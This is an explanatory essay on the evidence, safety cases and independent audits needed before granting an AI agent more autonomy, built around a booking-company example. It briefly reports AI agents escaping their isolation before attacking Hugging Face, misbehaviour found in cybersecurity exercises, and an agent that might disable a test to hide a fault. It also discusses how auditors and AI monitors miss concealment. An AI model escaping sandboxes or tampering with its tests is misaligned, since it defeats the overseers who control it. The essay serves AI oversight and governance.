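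The booking company can therefore keep the audit risk model for faults that it and its customers could recover from. For those faults, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is sensible and the trials provide useful evidence. But no number of clean trials that the company could realistically run would justify letting the agent change the shared component without approval. The company has to ask for a different kind of evidence or exclude that component from the agent's added autonomy.

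## What to demand when the worst case is catastrophic

The decision-maker can divide the actions the agent would take on its own into two groups. If everyone affected could recover from an action's worst outcome, the decision-maker sets a tolerable failure rate and uses trials to test whether the agent meets it. Any other action needs a separate argument, backed by evidence, that the catastrophe won't happen, and a person continues to approve the action until someone has made that argument.

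### Sorting by worst credible loss

She first draws a line at the largest loss from a single cause that the company could pay in full and that every victim could survive. Suppose the booking company is worth $20 million, serves 2,000 hotels and draws its line at $2 million. Harm that money can't repair, such as exposing guests' movements, is always over the line.

She then asks a security engineer to describe, step by step, the most damage the agent could do with each of its permissions. They don't estimate the likelihood yet, because they are only deciding what kind of evidence to ask for. If a loss is above the threshold, she looks for a limit on the agent that would reduce it.

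| Permission | Worst credible loss | Limit | Loss with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy a change to all hotels at once | $20 million, if it garbles every hotel's reservations at $10,000 each | Deploy to 100 hotels first, wait a week, and compare all reservations with a backup every night | $1.6 million |
| Rent cloud servers for testing | $2.9 million, if a loop rents 10,000 servers at $4 an hour for three days | The cloud provider refuses any spending over $5,000 a month | $5,000 a month |
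| Delete hotels' archived records | Beyond repair | The system hides the records at once but erases them only after 30 days | The cost of restoring them |
| Change the component that other companies copy | $500 million | None that the company can rely on | $500 million |

Narrower permissions are the most dependable limit, since an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. Spending caps are nearly as good if they apply to total spending, because a cap of $500 per purchase still allows an agent to spend $5 million over 10,000 purchases.

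Delays and reversible actions help only if somebody notices the problem in time. A fault that garbles reservations immediately would hit 100 hotels in its first week and cost $1 million. But a fault that lies dormant until February would have reached all 2,000 hotels by then. The nightly comparison is meant to catch that kind of fault. If it limits the damage to one day, at $800 a hotel, the loss is $1.6 million.

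The company has to test these limits by trying to break them from the agent's own account. This is much easier than testing the agent for rare disasters, because a spending cap can fail in only a few ways. It still takes skill, since OpenAI's agents got around their isolation before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes limits at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards that block misuse after release.

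A cap also repairs much of the damage that rare, huge losses do to the tolerable rate. The company can't tell from its records how heavy the tail of its losses is, and the average cost of a serious fault depends on that. Suppose the limits hold every loss to $2 million at most:

| Tail of the losses (k) | Average fault without the cap | Average fault with the cap | Tolerable rate with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
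| 4/3 | $20,000 | $18,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 1.1 | $55,000 | $27,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | Infinite | $35,000 | 1 in 1,750 |

The choice of k changes the tolerable fault rate by less than a factor of two with the cap, but without it determines whether any fault rate is tolerable. A cautious company could adopt a maximum fault rate of 1 in 1,750, which takes about 3,640 clean trials to support at a detection risk of 12.5%.

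The revised proposal lets the agent merge and deploy changes to the booking service within these limits, and this part of the proposal goes on the sampling track. The shared component is excluded from that track because no limit brings its worst credible loss below the threshold.

### Absolute limits in other fields

Aircraft designers can't cap the loss from a crash, so regulators limit the probability of a crash. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, permits more severe failures only at lower probabilities. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. For a catastrophic failure, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

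Nobody found that figure by testing. British regulators derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each way an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

A company whose agent has several routes to catastrophe would have to divide its own limit in the same way.

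The IEC 61508 standard has four "safety integrity levels" for functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. At level 1, a function that runs continuously may fail dangerously up to about once in 100,000 hours. At level 4, the limit is about once in 100 million hours.

US nuclear regulators aim for no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 years. This record is a reason not to assume that a calculated limit has been met in practice, though it isn't a fair test of the American goal because four of the five reactors were outside the United States.

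Britain also requires nuclear operators to keep reducing risk after they have met the upper limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British limits as an example. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

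Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million loss by 1 in 1,000. Its expected benefit is $20,000 a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to buy it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Critics find the principle vague and think it can encourage harmful caution and stifle innovation.

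### What supports a number that nobody can test

Engineers can claim a failure rate of one in a billion because they combine barriers. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that one barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Three independent barriers of that quality would all fail no more than once in a billion demands. Testing them separately takes about 9,000 tests, compared with 3 billion for testing the combination.

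The claim then depends on the failures being independent. A common cause with a probability of one in a million would make catastrophe about 1,000 times more likely. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for anything that could defeat several systems together, such as a fire in one part of the aircraft, a bird strike, or the same design mistake in two devices. With narrow exceptions, it also rules out designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is thought to be. A company could adopt the same rule for agents. A design in which the agent and its automated reviewer run on the same model would break the rule, because one shared blind spot might be enough to cause a disaster.

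The FAA relies on "development assurance" for software too complex to test in every state. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it, with more rigour the worse a failure could be. This method is hard to apply to a large language model, because the model's behaviour comes from training and not from a list of requirements. It works much better for the ordinary software that enforces a spending cap or a permission. The best evidence against catastrophe will therefore usually be about the controls around the agent.

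The remaining support comes from experience. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Agents have only a short record, and much of it comes from models that companies have already replaced.

### Safety cases

Engineers combine such varied evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

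The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A good case also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, along with any answer to them. If the booking company wanted its agent to change the shared component alone, its main claim might be that no change by the agent will let attackers into other companies' systems. Part of the case might look like this:

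| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No version goes out without a 14-day wait | 50 attempts to release one early from the agent's account failed | An administrator could remove the delay by mistake | Answered: a separate system with its own administrator also enforces it |
| Testers would find a security hole during the wait | They found 18 of 20 planted holes | A real hole may be unlike the planted ones | Open |
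| The company could withdraw a bad version in time | It withdrew a harmless test version within an hour | Other companies keep their own copies and may not update them | Open |

The two open doubts are enough reason to refuse the agent more autonomy, because the company will have no way to limit the damage if the testers miss a hole. A person therefore keeps approving every change to this component.

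AI developers have begun to write documents of this kind. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk came close to being a safety case, as did its longer Risk Report in August 2026. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a company called RobotCorp. That case builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind, which relied on arguments that models were unable to cause the harm. The RobotCorp case relies more on oversight and other safeguards, so it is less weakened by many of the doubts that would have defeated an argument from inability.

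That case includes the claim that agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans. The doubt recorded against this claim is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, whether or not it is stealthy. The case lists this doubt as unresolved and rates it "High", but argues that an open doubt shows where the case needs more evidence and doesn't prove that it will fail. That is reasonable for work in progress. Someone deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy should be stricter, and refuse if the open doubt concerns the last barrier before a catastrophe.

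In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

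A safety case can also become an exercise in justifying a decision already made. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Recording doubts offers some protection, particularly if the company rewards people for finding them.

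### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability has to allow for a flaw:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the result is

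0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011, or 11 in a million

This is 11 times the figure in the safety case, and about 10 of the 11 parts come from the possibility of a flaw. Polishing the argument's own estimate therefore achieves very little:

| Improvement | Chance of catastrophe, per million |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 |
| Refine the argument's estimate to 1 in a billion | 10 |
| Add an independent argument, also with a 1% chance of a flaw | 1.1 |
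| Add a safeguard that cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000 if the argument is flawed | 1.1 |

Flaws can lie in the underlying theory, in the model built from it or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues looked for rough evidence of how common such flaws are. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

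One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could ever be reassured. They reply that the independent argument in the table helps because both arguments would have to be wrong at once. But the arguments have to be truly independent, since two that both assume a model can't hide its abilities could both be wrong if it can.

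For AI, a 1% chance of a flaw looks optimistic. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour the company later found in its cybersecurity exercises, and METR found serious weaknesses in one of Anthropic's risk arguments while accepting its conclusion. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the same calculation gives a risk of about 101 in a million. An assessor who reads "one in a million" in an AI system's safety case should first ask what would happen if the argument were wrong, and then how the writer arrived at the number.

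### Risk limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues compare two ways of deciding when an AI system is too dangerous. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might limit how many percentage points its system can add to the chance of a cyberattack costing a given amount. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards.

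Risk thresholds are better in principle because they are about the harm itself. They let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and they make it harder to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable. But they need risk estimates, which are very unreliable for AI, while capabilities are easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

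A number copied from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk to accept from AI agents, because limits vary widely. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Comparing limits also requires knowing what each one covers. US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, and now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit looks looser, but it allows about the same total risk because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

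The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) uses tiers of capability to judge the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. For the main risks, a developer that signs it must define measurable tiers in advance, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must give its reasons in writing, along with the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

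That written justification resembles a safety case, but the Code sets no numerical limit on risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk to accept, although setting that level in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. The Code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026.

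The leading companies' own frameworks don't limit probability either:

| Framework | Harm in view | Condition for going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | The remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 version | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
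| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Global catastrophe | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the whole industry |

The two OpenAI documents differ by a factor of at least 100 in the financial loss they treat as severe. OpenAI wrote the one with the lower figure to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under that framework, the company treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, which is a useful safety margin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the other document, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The same criticism applies to Anthropic's "strong argument". Readers of these frameworks can't tell whether an acceptable risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

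The thresholds do have consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, announced stronger monitoring and security after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but didn't rule out a release.

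*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also revising the framework itself. When a developer changes its rules as a model approaches a limit, outsiders should compare the old and new versions before they trust the result, even though the revision may well make the rules stricter.

### What caution costs

Adding safeguards and refusing autonomy both have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Refusing autonomy can make people less safe. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until someone proved them safe beyond doubt, the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has avoided would presumably have happened. For the booking company, a 14-day wait on the shared component would leave any known security hole open for 14 days, so the company would need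 a faster way to make urgent repairs that a person has approved.

Anthropic makes a related argument about competition. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This could be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument is also much weaker for a company that merely uses an agent, because competition between AI developers doesn't oblige a booking company, for example, to let its agent change a shared component.

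The opposite complaint is that the numbers behind an absolute limit are invented. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce whatever estimate it wants, with a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having a different assessor estimate each step on the path to harm, so that nobody can manipulate the total.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. The paper also considers the worry that any imagined disaster, however improbable, could justify prohibiting almost anything if it were terrible enough. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

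Both sides are partly right. Nobody should approve an agent because a calculation put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but an estimate that is wrong by a large factor can still be good enough for choosing between two options.

Suppose 200 of the booking agent's 10,000 yearly changes touch the shared component. If two engineers each spend an hour reviewing every one of those changes, at $150 an hour, the review costs $60,000 a year. The expected loss from a hole in the component is $50 million a year, so reviewers who caught only half the holes would save $25 million. The review is worth paying for unless the estimated loss is more than 400 times too high. Ten-minute approvals for the other 9,800 changes would cost about $245,000 a year. If the agent caused serious faults at its tolerable rate, catching all of them would save only about $200,000.

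## Choosing the level of assurance and the assessor

The booking company plans to run trials on its agent's ordinary changes, and to keep a person approving changes to the shared component until it has a complete safety case. In both cases, the decision-maker will rely on someone else to examine the evidence. An assessor who reads the vendor's summary and one who spends a year in the vendor's offices might both report finding no problem, but the second report deserves far more trust. The decision-maker has to decide how much the assessor must be able to see, and who the assessor should be.

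### Four levels for AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word and more on what she sees for herself.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
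| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from the outside; its written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inside of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
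| 3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus the computing hardware, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments that start soon.

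A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures in the safeguards, but she can't find a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do, a system nobody told her about, or anything the company is deliberately hiding. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Limited assurance conclusions are worded negatively like this, and people in some other fields wouldn't call the work an audit.

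At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers receive. She can catch carelessness, rules that staff ignore, and favourable results picked from a larger set. But she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her and that the parts she sampled resemble the rest.

A level 3 auditor drops most of that trust and should find most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties are colluding. Level 4 is meant to provide the confidence governments want from arms-control treaties. It should expose even small hidden training runs, though a completely new method of evasion could still defeat it.

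An auditor can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong thing, which the paper calls an abstraction error. She might test a company's flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with broader permissions, or the company might relax a filter after she leaves. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the risk, since nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an evaluator inside AI companies, but the facts of the incident support the argument.

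Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They leave other choices of level open, because the right level depends on how much an audit costs and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Dividing the work between developer and customer

The booking company would lose money on even the cheapest of these audits. Having a person approve every change costs about $250,000 a year, and a level 1 audit starts at $300,000. The company's own test of 2,079 changes would cost about $52,000 in examiners' time. Auditing one small deployment should be much cheaper than auditing an AI developer, but it would still have to cost less than the approvals it replaces.

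The developer can spread the cost of a deep audit of its model over all its customers. If 2,000 companies use the model, a $1 million audit costs $500 per company. The developer also controls access to the training records and internal systems that the auditor needs, and no single customer could demand that access. So the developer should commission the deep audit, and each customer should test its own permissions, safeguards and work.

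A customer still needs to do its own part of the assessment even if the developer has done the other part. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), says that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. A weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it has better software around it. An audit of the model may therefore understate what the booking company's agent can do with the tools the company has given it.

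### Matching the level to the autonomy step

The following table is a proposal. It applies the earlier arguments about capped losses and hidden faults, and no standard-setter has endorsed it.

| Autonomy step | Minimum assurance | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, capped and reversible harm, such as edits to a test copy of the software | A colleague outside the team that runs the agent reads a sample of its logs | Mistakes show quickly and cost little |
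| Larger harm that is capped and recoverable, such as the staged deployments to hotels | An internal assessor with no stake in the result runs the full trials; the model has had at least a level 1 audit | The trials can test the tolerable rate, and the cap limits the damage if the assessor is wrong |
| Capped harm that someone has both a reason and the means to hide | An outside assessor may examine anything in the deployment, as at level 3 | Levels 1 and 2 depend on honest disclosure |
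| Harm that victims couldn't recover from, such as a hole in the shared component | The same access, level 3 assurance about the model, and a safety case with no open doubt about the last barrier | Trials can't show that the fault is rare enough |
| A possible part in a global catastrophe, such as agents that help to train their own successors | Level 3 assurance about the whole developer, and level 4 once it is feasible | The developer may be wrong about its own models, and competitors and governments can't rely on its word |

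An internal assessor is enough for the first two kinds of step because a wrong answer would do limited harm. She still needs some independence from the project. In the booking company, she might report to the finance director rather than the head of engineering, who wants his reviewers' time back.

Concealment calls for a different kind of assessment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the people who run the agent are hiding a problem that puts it over the limit. An assessor who sees only what they choose to show her can't reduce that 10% by running more trials, so she can't meet the company's 5% target for audit risk.

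Hiding a problem can be simple. A project manager could leave out one bad week, or a vendor could supply a better configuration for the test than for daily use. The agent itself might disable a test. The decision-maker should find out who would lose from a bad result and who could alter the evidence before the assessor sees it. If the same person or system fits both descriptions, she should move the step to the third row. She can also make the evidence harder to alter. Once the booking company stores its logs out of the agent's reach and has a person check every change to the tests, the agent has much less opportunity to hide a fault, and the second row may be enough.

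Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies them access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The booking company's assessor could apply this by giving no credit for any safeguard that the vendor won't let her examine.

The last two rows amount to a refusal for now, because nobody can yet carry out a level 3 audit of a whole AI developer. Refusing slows the booking company only a little, since engineers can go on reviewing the few changes to the shared component. A developer whose agents do much of its research would lose far more speed. That gives developers a reason to fund work on level 3 methods, but it doesn't make a level 2 audit any better at finding what someone has hidden.

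### Payment and control

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading three aspects of independence from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, whether an AI auditor shares technical components with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

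The control grade is 0 when an organisation reviews itself, 1 when a second team in the same reporting line does the review, and 2 when the reviewer is a separate organisation paid by the one it audits. Most outside audits of algorithms are now at grade 2. Grade 3 requires that someone other than the audited organisation appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

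An auditor who depends on one client for her income has a reason to keep that client happy. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues would limit this conflict of interest by having auditors earn revenue from several sources, disclose the terms of each engagement, and wait before moving between jobs at audit firms and AI companies. At level 3, they would not let the audited company pay the auditor.

The right to block publication can be just as damaging, because readers never learn what they have missed. Suppose auditors write 100 reviews of AI companies, 30 of them unfavourable, and the companies block 20 of those 30. The public sees 80 reviews, only 10 of them (12.5%) unfavourable. Even if each published review is accurate, together they make the industry look much safer than the auditors found it. A decision-maker who receives a favourable report should therefore ask whether she would have received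 an unfavourable one.

### When the assessor is also an AI

An assessor may want to use an AI model to examine thousands of trials, since people are slow and expensive. If that model shares a blind spot with the automated reviewer, it will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fraction p of serious faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The chance that both miss a given fault is

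P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each miss 10% of problems, both miss the same problem 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. With a correlation of 1, the second model catches nothing that the first misses.

Extra AI assessors help less than one might expect. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then n assessors are worth only

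n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five assessors are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Switching to another developer's model doesn't fully solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes.

Even systems with no shared parts can fail together when some cases are hard for all of them. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Human examiners may likewise miss a subtle fault that the models miss. But they share none of the models' technical components, so an assessment earns the top grade for this aspect if people redo the checks that decide its result.

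The last aspect is the evidence. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the agent can't change, but its provider can, get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness holds a fingerprint of them that would reveal later tampering, and 3 if the technology also prevents anyone from fabricating them in the first place. The booking company could grade its options like this:

| Arrangement | Control | Shared components | Evidence | Overall |
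| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal assessor, AI checker on the agent's own model, ordinary logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same assessor and logs, but people redo the deciding checks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside firm paid by the company, AI checker on the agent's own model, witnessed logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside firm paid by the company, people redo the deciding checks, witnessed logs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

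The third arrangement costs more than the second but gets a lower grade. A company could easily end up with the third by replacing its internal assessor with a well-known firm without asking which model the firm uses.

Taking the lowest grade is harsh. The third arrangement gets the same 0 as an agent's report on itself, although an outside firm with a flawed AI checker would surely find some faults that the agent didn't mention. The grades are better for finding the weakest part of an audit than for measuring how useful the audit is.

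The same caution applies to the paper's model-based estimate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate assumes that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family have a shared cause, and that the internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6. Nobody measured either value in a real audit. A more robust result is that such an audit finds no faults in half of the model's fault classes, whatever those two values are.

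Trustworthy records can also leave out what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that tracked public web pages and found 298 whose content had changed. The length of 294 of them had stayed the same, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed them, however secure its records were. They want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. Such a statement would have helped in Anthropic's first search for past incidents, which left out some relevant transcripts.

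### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, lists five conditions such work must meet to be credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories lead evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies agreed.

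In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access. The arrangement meets the Forum's conditions only in part:

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic and METR |
| --- | --- |
| The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't tie payment to findings | METR runs on donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models |
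| The company embeds several organisations with different expertise | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others |
| The evaluator can publish its findings and evidence, apart from narrow, time-limited redactions | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| The company can't retaliate, and funding continues after an unflattering result | METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for payment, but does depend on it for access |
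| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |

The publication terms are clearly better than those for METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Under an approach METR published the same month, METR may also disclose whether a company has redacted a report and whether its findings depend significantly on the missing material.

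Redaction still limits what readers can check. The Forum's conditions allow a company to protect critical interests in intellectual property, so they might not have prevented the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Even if an evaluator has excellent access and full editorial control, the public may still have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

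For that assessment, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is close to a level 2 audit in length and access, but it covered a single question. An audit of all the company's safeguards would need many more people.

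Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw.

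Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They now rule out a veto, but the objection about authority remains. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away because the law gives them access, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, likewise asks whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight.

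Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He points to the members' shared funders and to staff who have moved between members and AI companies. One member's chief executive, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*), so evaluators are largely writing the rules for their own independence.

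Those rules are in AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

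Most of these gaps look fixable. A rule could cover job offers and donors' investments, and waiting periods would slow the movement of staff. Evaluators' hope of future access is harder to remove while companies choose who evaluates them. Strict rules could also exclude many of the people who know how to test an advanced model, because they have worked at an AI company or alongside one. An evaluator with no such ties may be independent but unable to recognise a serious fault, which would also raise detection risk.

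Large investments could change the field quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also has a commercial interest in businesses trusting AI, because it helps them deploy it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes.

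Access and money matter little if a company can ignore the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. That would suit decisions about autonomy well, because a company could agree in advance which claims must hold before it gives its agents more freedom.

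### The White House Accord

The US government has started pushing for outside audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

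*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies have also set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

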